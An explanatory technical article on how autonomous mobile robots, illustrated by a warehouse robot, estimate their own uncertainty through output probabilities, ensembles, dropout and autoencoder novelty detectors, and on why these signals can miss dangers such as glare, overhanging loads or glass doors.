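# Safety assurance for autonomous mobile robots that adapt their behaviour to their own uncertainty

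## What makes a mobile robot unsafe, and what self-assessment adds

An autonomous mobile robot navigates without anyone steering it, often in spaces with people in them. Examples include warehouse carts, pavement delivery robots, four-legged inspection machines and driverless cars. The robot's software sometimes gets the surroundings wrong, and engineers have to keep those errors from hurting anyone. One approach is to have the robot continuously estimate how likely its perception, its position estimate or its plan is to be wrong. This estimate is the robot's self-assessment. When the estimated chance of error is high, the robot can slow down, switch to a simpler behaviour, stop, or call a person for help. Whether this makes the robot safer depends on what tends to go wrong, and on whether the estimated chance of error rises when it does.

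### From sensing to motion

A mobile robot repeats the same loop many times a second. Its sensors measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to describe what is nearby and locate the robot on the map. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and the motors and brakes carry them out. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, call these steps sense, understand, decide and act. They separate understanding from deciding, so that registering a box on the floor is part of understanding and braking for it is a decision. A wrong understanding hurts nobody until the robot acts on it, so the robot can still act cautiously when its understanding is poor.

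Errors accumulate as a mobile robot senses, plans and acts. In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Simon Burton, a vehicle safety engineer at Bosch, describes how this happens in driverless cars. The sensors return noisy, incomplete data, and the algorithms that interpret the data add further imprecision. The planner has to choose an action based on that interpretation, and the action's effect depends on factors such as tyre grip. Other road users then react, which changes the scene again.

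A robot can become dangerous because a part fails, such as a brake or a wheel sensor. Safety engineers work out which failures could cause an injury and add a backup or a check. But a robot can also become dangerous while every part works to specification, because the software misinterprets the scene. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes how the car industry has a separate standard for each problem, ISO 26262 for component faults and ISO 21448 for functions that work as designed but still fall short. Engineers call the circumstances that expose such a shortfall triggering conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle whose cameras measure the distance to the footpath. In strong sunlight at a low angle, the measurements are inaccurate even though the cameras have no fault, and the shuttle may drive too close to people on the footpath.

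*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) attributes the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, to an error like this, in which perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Engineers want self-assessment mainly for such errors, which no hardware check will catch.

### A warehouse robot and what its scanner misses

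One example is a warehouse robot that weighs 150 kg and drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. At that speed it has about 170 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain by falling 11 centimetres, and enough to injure a person's ankle. Its safety laser scanner measures distances in one horizontal plane close to the floor and can trigger the brakes independently of the main software. It also has cameras and a learned model (a neural network trained on example images) to detect objects outside that plane, such as a load that overhangs the edge of a rack at chest height.

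Real warehouse robots have the same gap. The scanners on the commercial MiR250 sit 200 mm above the floor. In the *Obstacle detection* chapter of the user guide, the maker warns that the robot cannot reliably detect overhangs above that height, pallets below it, glass walls, or drops such as stairwells and loading docks. *Hallucinating robots* (2018) gives the example of a table, where a flat laser scan detects only the legs.

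Safety lasers have to sit low, where objects can also block their view. *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021) compared sensors for detecting people in an industrial setting. Objects often blocked the laser's view, and the methods that relied on it did worst overall. In a less crowded storage area, the best of these methods beat all but the newest 3D laser and depth-camera detectors, so performance depends heavily on clutter. The laser delivered 12.5 scans a second, so a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 12 centimetres between scans.

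Cameras fill the gap only partly. The MiR250 has 3D cameras, but its maker tells customers not to count them as a safety measure in their risk assessment. The cameras miss thin objects, misjudge depth on repetitive patterns, and may detect obstacles that aren't there in strong direct light. According to *General safety precautions*, from the same guide, the laser scanners are the robot's only safety-rated sensors. Safety-certified 3D cameras do exist. The sensor maker SICK sells one certified to performance level c, on a reliability scale from a to e, and advertises it for detecting obstacles above the scanner's plane. But the robot in the example uses ordinary cameras and a learned model, and nobody has certified either.

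### Listing the unsafe conditions

Engineers have to settle where a robot will work before they can list what might go wrong. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, argue that nobody can show a system to be safe except in a defined context. The definition has to be tighter than usual for robots because there may be no human operator to handle surprises. A robot's operating conditions (called its "operational design domain" in standards) are the places, weather, light, traffic and tasks it is designed for. For the warehouse robot, they might be one building, a level concrete floor, electric light plus any daylight from the loading doors, adult staff in safety shoes, forklifts, and the job of carrying bins between marked stations while people do the loading.

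Osborne and Hawkins propose starting with coarse entries and refining an entry once the safety analysis shows that it matters, because cataloguing every conceivable object by size, texture and colour would be unmanageable. In their "moisture" example, it may make no difference whether water comes from rain or a spill, but it makes a large difference whether the water ends up on the floor, where it lengthens braking, or on a lens. Hawkins and colleagues describe a case that needs more detail. "Wall" is too coarse an entry for an office robot because laser sensors may fail to detect a translucent wall, so the builders should also record the material. This advice seems sensible, but most of the difficulty is in spotting which details matter, and it relies on the analysts to do that.

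Next, the builders ask what could injure someone. The MiR250 guide warns that the robot may drive over someone's feet, which its protective fields do not take into account. It may also hit a ladder with a person on it or go over the edge of a loading dock. The severity of an injury also depends on the surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues reckon that a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make the impact faster than the planner predicted.

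Analysts then ask what could make perception fail. In HAZOP, a standard technique for this, they apply a list of guidewords to each component. For the camera model, "less" would mean that it detects fewer objects than are there, and "part of" would mean that it detects the rack but not the load sticking out of it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest some extra guidewords for autonomous systems, including "erroneous but credible" for information that is wrong but looks correct.

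For the warehouse robot, four of the resulting entries might look like this:

| Condition | Harm it could cause | Sign by which the robot might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Glare from an open loading door | The camera model misses an overhanging load, and the robot hits it or brings it down on someone | Large areas of the image are pure white |
| Dirty lens | A smear hides a person bending into the robot's path above the scanner's plane | One patch of the image stays the same while the robot moves |
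| Unfamiliar obstacle, such as a ladder with someone on it | The model labels the space as free, and the person falls | The image scores as unlike the training images |
| Lost position estimate | The robot drives towards an unguarded loading dock | Laser scans no longer fit the map |

Some of these signs are more reliable than others. A patch that never changes while the robot moves is almost certainly dirt, and simple code can check for it. The unfamiliar obstacle is the hardest to catch, because the sign depends on software that may find nothing unusual in the image. For the loading dock, customers can mark forbidden zones on the MiR250's map, but the manufacturer warns that a position error can take the robot into one. It tells customers to install physical barriers, which sometimes work better than any amount of self-assessment.

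No such list is complete. In *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2026) worked with practitioners on four industrial robots, one of them mobile. They argue that intuition, experience and existing checklists typically uncover only a limited part of the uncertainty. They propose a tool that lets engineers question a language model about their robot's requirements. Sixteen practitioners tried it and rated its usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average, but the trial did not measure whether the tool made anyone's list more complete.

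Open surroundings make the problem worse. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes mobile robots in work yards with cyclists and much other traffic, where engineers can hardly foresee every relevant condition. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) also points out that an obstacle in a given spot may only become dangerous when other obstacles stand in particular places. Engineers cannot write rules for conditions they have not identified, which is the main attraction of a general estimate of how likely the robot is to be wrong.

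### Noise, missing knowledge and distribution shift

Suppose the camera model gives only a 70 percent probability that the space ahead is clear. The image may not contain enough information to tell, because the light is dim or the rack is far away. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the scene and the sensor. Or the image may be sharp but unlike anything in the model's training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

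Kendall and Gal brought the distinction into computer vision with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its aleatoric estimate rose at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. In one image, the network failed to mark a footpath. The epistemic estimate was high there, but the aleatoric estimate was not. They concluded that an aleatoric estimate alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. This matters for the warehouse robot because a strange object in good light makes a clear picture, so the aleatoric estimate may stay low.

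They also described epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data will remove, and many researchers have since used this as the definition. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it does not hold in general. In the counterexample, inputs are of two kinds, 0 and 1. Every training example is of kind 0, and its label is a coin flip. For inputs of kind 1, the label equals a hidden bit, set once at the start by a fair coin flip. Anyone who knew the bit could predict this label perfectly, so all the uncertainty about it is epistemic. But examples of kind 0 carry no information about the bit, so the uncertainty stays at log 2 (one bit) however many of them are added. A single example of kind 1 would reduce it to zero.

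In a warehouse, another million images from the night shift may not improve the model's performance in low sun, while images from one bright afternoon by the loading doors might improve it a lot. Real training data may overlap with what the robot meets later, and Young covers that case too. If one example in 10,000 comes from the rare kind, 5,000 examples still leave at least a quarter of the original uncertainty. Advice to collect more data is therefore poor unless it specifies where to collect it.

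Estimates of the two uncertainties do not separate well, so a robot cannot reliably respond to noise by slowing down and to missing knowledge by calling someone. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), cites experiments in which aleatoric estimators detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, which is hard to reconcile with Kendall and Gal's conclusion. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats the two-way split itself as too simple for machine learning. The distinction still helps engineers choose between fixes such as a cleaner lens and different training images, but it is much less useful for choosing the robot's response during operation.

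Missing knowledge usually shows up through distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Burton's example is Volvo, which began testing its automated driving system in Australia in 2017. The developers had trained the system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and to predict their paths, but it could not handle kangaroos, which account for 90 percent of the country's collisions between vehicles and animals. In a warehouse, something as ordinary as a new supplier's shiny shrink-wrap can cause a shift, and the robot's test results then no longer describe how it behaves, even though the robot itself has not been changed.

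Average test scores give little warning of this. Hodge and colleagues object that such scores, computed on a fixed dataset, hide local failures. For example, if one test image in a thousand shows an overhanging load, a model that misses every such load can still score 99.9 percent. A model can also leave out something relevant altogether, without anything in the system detecting the omission. Burton and McDermid call this ontological uncertainty and hold that resolving it takes measures from outside the system. If they are right, even very good self-assessment is not enough on its own.

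### What safety assurance asks for

Safety assurance means showing someone who did not build the robot that its risk is acceptable in stated operating conditions. A robot might be safe even if no one can show this. The usual product is an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Hawkins and colleagues want a reviewer who is independent of the design work and, for high-risk systems, perhaps from a different organisation.

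Much depends on what counts as "acceptable", and engineering does not settle that. Hawkins and colleagues start by assuming that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Burton and McDermid complain that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for how many unknown triggering conditions may remain. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of some thirty specialists, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

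A robot can leave the stated conditions of its safety argument without anyone noticing. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that its builders have cleared for rain but not for snow. Rain can turn to sleet and then to snow, with no obvious point at which the robot leaves the conditions it was cleared for. A safety argument that covers only rain then gives no assurance unless the robot can detect that the argument no longer applies. Self-assessment is one possible way to detect this.

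### Silence in danger and alarm in safety

Hawkins and colleagues analyse a robot's decisions by comparing what is really there with what the software has registered, then considering each option. If the software has registered an object in the robot's path, the robot can steer round it or stop. If it hasn't, the planner can't steer round the object, and carrying on ends in a collision, though a milder one at low speed. The robot should therefore slow down or stop for an object of which it has no record, so it needs some other reason to do so. A low self-assessment is such a reason, because it marks the camera model's "clear" as unreliable, even though it does not reveal the overhanging load.

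Self-assessment can fail by missing an unsafe situation or by raising an alarm in a safe one. The miss rate is the share of unsafe situations that trigger no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe situations that trigger one. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 trips down an aisle and 10 of them are unsafe. With a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, it raises an alarm on nine of the 10 unsafe trips and on about 200 of the safe ones.

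Those 200 needless alarms can cause harm. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a driverless car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there, and the car behind runs into it. A robot that halts across a warehouse aisle is in the way of the next forklift. Staff who have restarted it 200 times without finding a hazard will probably stop looking before they press the button.

Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and harder to detect, because it leaves no trace until the robot hits something. The self-assessment often uses the same image as the camera model, so an image that misleads the model can also mislead the self-assessment. Kendall and Gal suggest that the car in the 2016 crash might have avoided disaster if its software had been able to assign high uncertainty to its wrong answer. That may be true, but a white trailer against a bright sky can look much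 like the sky, and there is no guarantee that an uncertainty estimate would have risen.

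## Measuring uncertainty inside a learned model

A robot's estimate of its own uncertainty has to be a number that its software can compute while the robot drives. The most obvious choice is the probability that a neural network outputs with its answer. Engineers can also train the network to predict its own error, compare the outputs of several trained copies, or run one copy repeatedly with random parts switched off. These measures differ a lot in how much computation they need, but rather less in how well they predict failure.

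### Output probability

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera model sorts the space ahead into "clear", "rack" and "load". Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers read these numbers as probabilities and can turn them into a single uncertainty score, either by taking the gap between the two highest or by computing the entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the classes. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it peaks at 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.5. The network already computes the probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

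Training pushes the probabilities towards the right answer on the training images, but it does not determine the network's output for an object that belongs to none of the classes. Softmax still divides the full probability among the known classes. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested this with first-person video of people's activities, holding out a fifth of the activity classes as unfamiliar. The top probability averaged 0.738 on the unfamiliar activities and 0.663 on the familiar ones, so a robot that stopped when this score was low would have stopped more readily for familiar activities. They suggest the likely reason is that the unfamiliar activities resembled familiar ones in appearance and motion, so the network confidently assigned them to the nearest known class.

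### Predicted variance

For a quantity such as the distance to a rack, the network can output a best estimate μ and a variance σ² alongside it. The standard deviation σ then serves as an error bar. Nobody has to label the training data with the correct σ, because a loss called the Gaussian negative log-likelihood trains both outputs from the true distance y alone. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one example is:

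(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Dividing by σ² reduces the loss from a large error when the error bar is wide, while the logarithm increases the loss as the error bar widens. If the estimate is off by 0.2 metres, the loss is about −1.1 with σ at 0.2. An overconfident σ of 0.05 raises it to 5.0, and an overcautious σ of 1 raises it to 0.02. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error.

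But training favours them only on the training examples, because nothing else enters the loss. For an image unlike any of those, σ is an extrapolation that no example has corrected, so it can be small even when the error is large. This fits Kendall and Gal's conclusion that an estimate of noise alone cannot identify unfamiliar inputs. A network that has partly memorised its training data also learns error bars that are too narrow, because its errors on that data are smaller than its errors in use.

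The extra output adds almost no computing time. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot whose networks use this loss to predict the risk at possible next positions, and says the loss encourages calibrated variances. That seems right for crowds like those in the training data. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) treats the learned variance output as central to the instability that makes tests based on a single training run unreliable.

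### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different order. The networks all fit the training images about equally well, but they can disagree on other images. Disagreement is an indirect sign that the training data was not enough to determine the answer.

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of copies of the network. Some versions reduce this computation by sharing most of the network and varying only the last few layers. Such approximations are common enough that the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) classifies them as a separate family.

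Dropout needs only one trained network. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same image, and the spread of answers over 20 to 50 runs serves as the uncertainty estimate. This saves training time but not running time. The estimate also depends on how many units are switched off, since too few give almost no spread and too many make the predictions less accurate.

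Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, used a version of dropout that learns its dropout rates during training. The single network took about 2.6 hours to train, while an ensemble of ten took about 10 hours, even on a much faster processor. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), which concerns robots that map their surroundings, gives the usual view that ensembles are often more accurate and better calibrated but require significantly more computation.

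Some robots use both ensembles and dropout. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), an ensemble of three networks predicts where a legged robot's feet will land on the terrain ahead. Each network runs 20 times with dropout, so every estimate takes 60 passes.

### Five models and a possible collision

Suppose five copies of the model each estimate the probability that the warehouse robot will hit something if it carries on. In case A, all five give 0.5. In case B, they give 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a robot that keeps only the average cannot tell them apart.

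Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, give the standard formula for separating them:

disagreement = entropy of the average probability − average entropy of the individual probabilities

The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both cases. In case A, each copy's entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. In case B, the entropy is 0.286 bits for each of the four extreme answers and 1 bit for the middle one. The average is (4 × 0.286 + 1) / 5 = 0.429 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.57 bits.

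In case A, the copies agree that the image is ambiguous. A closer look or better light might help, but thousands more images of the same kind probably wouldn't. In case B, four of the five copies give firm answers that contradict each other, which suggests a gap in the training data, so the image is worth saving and labelling. The robot should brake in both cases, because an even chance of hitting something is unacceptable whatever its cause. If it braked only when the copies disagreed, it would drive on in case A.

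Bernardino and Aparicio simulated classification problems and supposed that a person could check only the 10 percent of answers ranked most suspicious. Ranking answers by the copies' disagreement alone caught fewer errors than ranking them by the entropy of the average in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Adding copies did not help. In the settings where the copies' scatter varied most, the gap grew from 13 points with three copies to 57 with fifty. The simulations used random numbers rather than camera images, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a robot. But the reason for it, that the entropy of the average already includes disagreement as one of its two parts, should still apply. The entropy of the average therefore looks like the better signal for deciding when to brake, while disagreement is more useful for choosing which images to collect.

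### An early test with moving obstacles

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) describes an early collision-avoidance system that measured uncertainty by how much its predictions disagreed. Five small networks, each trained on a different random sample of the robot's experience, used the obstacle's recent positions and speeds to predict the probability of collision for each of 11 possible motions. Each network ran 20 times with dropout, which gave 100 predictions per motion and took 32 milliseconds per step on average. The system ran only in simulation, with one robot and one moving obstacle.

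The robot then chose the motion with the lowest cost:

cost = 200 × variance of the predictions + 25 × average collision probability + 2 × time to the goal

In the five-model example, the variance is 0 in case A and 0.162 in case B. Leaving out travel time, the formula gives 12.5 for case A, about 45 for case B, and 25 for a motion that every network predicts will end in a collision. Choosing the lowest value would therefore favour the predicted collision over case B. This ranking is odd but harmless as long as some motion through clearly free space is available.

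Lütjens and colleagues made their robot steer away from uncertain regions because slowing down is not always safe, for instance on a motorway. In earlier work by Kahn and colleagues, the penalty on uncertainty had also depended on speed. Penalising uncertainty caused problems in training, because a cautious robot never tries the manoeuvres it needs to learn. In one hard training case, a policy trained with a constant penalty collided in 80 percent of runs. Lütjens and colleagues therefore began training with a large negative penalty, which rewarded the robot for trying uncertain motions, and gradually raised it.

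Lütjens and colleagues tested the robot by corrupting its observations in four ways that were absent from its training. Total variance over the 11 motions averaged 0.36 under familiar conditions. It rose to 0.82 with added noise, 1.37 with the obstacle's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing and 2.41 with the obstacle's position hidden. The robot had fewer collisions than the same system without the variance penalty in three of the four conditions. With missing observations, both systems had about the same number of collisions, but the one without the penalty took longer to reach its goal. The paper plots the collisions but does not give exact counts.

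All four tests degraded the measurements but did not change the obstacle's behaviour. In a further test, a robot trained with obstacles that make way met obstacles that don't, and the uncertainty barely rose. This is a serious gap, because the paper's example of a dangerous surprise was an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle. The paper suggests that either the behaviour was not really new to the networks or dropout gives overconfident estimates, but its results do not show which explanation is correct.

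### Which signal predicts failure best

Recent comparisons use much larger networks, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motion. These networks start from random numbers and adjust them in steps to produce a motion. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how much two copies of a network would differ in each adjustment. They tested this on simulated tasks and on a physical robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background.

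Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. Guessing scores 50 percent. Disagreement between two copies reached 72 percent, 8 points above the next best method, a novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data. The entropy of one network's actions reached only 61 percent. This does not really contradict Bernardino and Aparicio. A robot arm can often pick up a bowl in several good ways, so a wide spread of possible actions need not mean that any of them is wrong, whereas an even chance of collision is a problem whatever its cause.

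A balanced accuracy of 72 percent is far below what a safety function needs. Römer and colleagues report that the method raised no alarm in 81 percent of successful runs. If both figures cover the same runs, the method missed about 37 percent of failures.

*ELLIPSE* (2026), which proposes a single-pass method, calls the delay from dropout and ensembles prohibitive for real-time robotics. Römer and colleagues' timings on the physical arm suggest that whether the delay is prohibitive depends on the version used. The last column shows how far the warehouse robot would travel during the delay at 1.5 metres per second.

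| Source of disagreement | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 78% | 251 ms | 38 cm |
| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms | 13 cm |
| Two copies, with the fewest calculations | 70% | 32 ms | 5 cm |
| One copy, with random changes to its weights | 68% | 29 ms | 4 cm |

For a robot sharing an aisle with people, 38 centimetres of extra travel is a lot to pay for 5 points of accuracy.

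Not every substitute that needs less computation works. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) made small random changes to the camera image and measured how much a simulated arm's actions varied. This measure had an AUROC of 0.496, which is no better than chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen moment shortly before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen earlier one. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activations reached 0.972, but they fitted and tested it on runs from the same starting positions. The classifier also raised more than three warnings per run on undisturbed images.

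In driving, ensembles have done better than dropout. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tried to use recorded data to predict how well a driving network would perform in a simulator. They gave more weight to a network's errors where its dropout runs disagreed. Across 82 networks, the weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with driving performance, compared with 0.61 for the best existing measure. Using an ensemble instead of dropout raised the correlation to 0.80. This helps an engineer choose between networks, but it does not provide warnings while a car is driving. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested warnings during simulated driving and found that ensembles detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms, even with few copies of the network.

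Gaus and colleagues found almost no difference between methods of measuring uncertainty in networks that recognise human activities. A robot would act on the network's answer or defer to a safer behaviour. On first-person video, where the network was right 63.5 percent of the time, the AUROC for picking out its errors was 0.666 for the entropy of the output probabilities, 0.647 for the entropy over 30 dropout runs and 0.673 for an ensemble of three. When the methods were set to act equally often, their decisions matched those of the plain output probability at least 97.8 percent of the time. The threshold for acting mattered far more than the method, and acting only on the most confident tenth of answers cut the error rate from 36.5 to 19.9 percent. They also trained weaker versions of the network, and below about 58 percent accuracy on this dataset the scores no longer ranked errors reliably,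 so a poor model's uncertainty scores tend to be poor too.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, raise a more basic doubt about what such comparisons measure. They repeated part of Römer and colleagues' simulated study and confirmed that disagreement between two copies tracks which tasks a robot arm tends to fail, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82. A score based on distance from the training data, which needs only one network, gave 0.77 and was up to about 50 times faster to compute.

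They then tested whether the scores could predict which attempts at the same task would fail. The ensemble scores had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55, entropy scores were near or below chance, and the best distance-based score reached 0.61. Part of the reason is that 44 percent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score computed before the attempt could predict. This result matters more for the warehouse robot than the good result across tasks, because the robot drives the same aisles all day and its engineers already know which job it is doing but need to know which trips are dangerous.

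*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) also notes that uncertainty can stay low for most of a failing run, with brief spikes near the start of the failure. Averaging over the run hides these spikes, so the paper's method takes the maximum over short windows instead. A warehouse robot that averaged its uncertainty over a whole aisle could miss the half-second in which the overhanging load was visible.

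### Copies that are wrong together

Suppose glare hides an overhanging load and all five copies give a collision probability of 0.05. The disagreement is 0 bits and the entropy of the average is 0.29 bits. Both signals indicate a safer moment than case A or case B, and the robot drives into the load.

Treating the copies in an ensemble as independent overstates the ensemble's reliability. If each of five copies missed 10 percent of overhanging loads, all five would miss the same load once in 100,000 times if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they all missed the same loads. For a load that the training images never showed, the rate is probably much closer to once in ten when the copies share the same design, training images and camera.

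Chavare's results also challenge the common assumption that ensembles are the gold standard, though they come from car-crash simulation rather than robotics. Ten networks learned from 85 simulated crashes to predict how far a point on a steel bumper moves, and the spread of their predictions set the width of an error band. Chavare found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The band from a single network using dropout contained the true movement throughout all five test crashes. A perfectly calibrated band would have contained it about 95 percent of the time, so the dropout band was somewhat too wide. Five tests on one bumper are also too few to show that dropout is the better method in general.

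*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which also concerns engineering simulation, explains how the copies in an ensemble can all be wrong without warning. Ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so it reveals an unfamiliar input only if the copies happen to respond to it differently. Engineers have to check by experiment whether they do. Copies that have learned very similar solutions give narrow error bars even when their shared answer is wrong.

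Large pre-trained networks make the problem worse. Training several from scratch usually takes too much computation, so engineers tend to fine-tune several copies of one network instead. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), such copies tend to settle on similar solutions and lack the diversity that an ensemble needs. Römer and colleagues built their ensembles this way and still got useful warnings, so the copies must have kept some differences. The lost diversity may partly explain the failures that the ensembles missed.

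Engineers can measure how often copies fail together. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines the "average wrong agreement" as the share of comparisons in which two copies give the same wrong answer. Five copies form 10 pairs, so three test images give 30 comparisons. If two copies agree on a wrong answer in 12 of them, the value is 0.4. For the warehouse robot, engineers could compute this separately for images with glare, dirty lenses and overhanging loads. If the value is high for one condition, they should not rely on disagreement between copies in that condition, even if it works well on average. But they can only do this for conditions they have thought to photograph and label, so a ladder that appears in none of their test images will not affect the value.

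## Detecting unfamiliar surroundings and developing failures

If all the copies of a camera model make the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it. Engineers therefore also look for warning signs that do not depend on the model's confidence. Separate software can check whether the current image resembles the training images, whether two sensors agree, whether the robot moved as predicted, and whether the delivery as a whole is still likely to succeed.

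### Reconstructing familiar images

A common type of novelty detector is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes an autoencoder that passes images of 9,600 pixels through a layer of only 16 units. Sixteen numbers cannot describe every possible image, so the network must rely on regularities in the training images, such as where the floor meets the walls, and it reconstructs images without those regularities poorly.

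The novelty score is usually the average squared error over the K pixels of the image:

error = (1/K) × Σ (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

Training an autoencoder to detect novelty requires neither labels nor examples of danger, which is a large practical advantage. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, credit Japkowicz and colleagues with the basic idea. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used it to decide when a robot should stop relying on its neural network. Richter and Roy doubted that ensembles and dropout would give accurate estimates for inputs very different from the training data.

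One study used a model race car that drove along hallways, with a network trained to avoid collisions. An autoencoder learned to reconstruct the training images, and the 99th percentile of its errors on those images became the threshold. When the error on a new image exceeded the threshold, the car switched from the network to a safe baseline behaviour. In familiar types of surroundings, the network let the car drive 50 percent faster than the baseline did. The car could also safely collect images for further training in unfamiliar surroundings, because it used the baseline there.

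Richter and Roy concluded that such a system could go into arbitrary environments without concern for whether its training was appropriate. That seems too strong, because it holds only if the autoencoder reconstructs every unfamiliar scene badly. The threshold also causes false alarms in familiar places, because it is set so that one training image in a hundred exceeds it. If the warehouse robot processed 10 images a second and ordinary new images exceeded the threshold as often as the training images, it would get a false alarm every 10 seconds on average.

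Hallways are easy to reconstruct because they look much alike. Chen and colleagues tried the same method on more than 45,000 road images from Mountain View, California, and compared them with images from an indoor track for model cars. The autoencoder produced blurry copies of both, so reconstruction error separated the two sets poorly. Pixel error is also a crude measure of how much an image has changed. In one of their examples, adding noise to an image gave an error of 91.7 and brightening it gave 90.6, although the brightened image was much closer to the original in structure.

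Chen and colleagues improved the results by first extracting the parts of the image that most influenced the steering network. They also replaced pixel error with a similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, where 1 means identical. Familiar road images then averaged about 0.7 and the track images nearly 0, and the method flagged all 500 track images. But telling a Californian road from an indoor track is much easier than spotting one strange object in a familiar aisle. Also, if the steering network does not respond to an overhanging load, the load will probably be missing from the extracted image too, so the method may not flag it.

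### Novelty and danger

Suppose the warehouse robot's autoencoder has an average error of 0.001 on ordinary aisle images, and an unfamiliar object raises the error to 0.04 on the pixels it covers. A new safety poster that fills 20 percent of the image raises the average to 0.0088, nearly nine times the normal value. The edge of an overhanging load that fills 1 percent raises it to only 0.0014. The harmless poster produces a higher average error than the load, which could injure someone, because the average depends on how much of the image is unfamiliar.

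A clean glass door is even harder to detect. The camera image shows the corridor behind the glass, and the training set contains thousands of images of open corridors. The autoencoder therefore reproduces the scene well, the novelty score stays low, and the robot drives into the door. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the image may be no more unusual than those taken just before and after it.

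Rausch and colleagues give a similar example from driving. Two images of pedestrians at a zebra crossing can look almost the same, although the car has to stop in one case and may continue in the other. They tested this problem on handwritten digits. They reproduced Richter and Roy's finding that an autoencoder trained on digits could recognise images of letters as novel. They then trained on only seven of the ten digits, so that the other three were new but drawn in much the same way. The plain autoencoder wrongly accepted many images of those three digits as familiar.

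Their remedy ties the autoencoder to the classifier it protects. They shaped its layers around the classifier's classes and measured reconstruction error by its effect on the classifier's output. This version detected all the novel images in their test. The approach is sensible because it accounts for whether a difference matters to the robot's decision. But digits on a blank background are very different from what a robot sees in a warehouse, where it meets objects that belong to no class at all.

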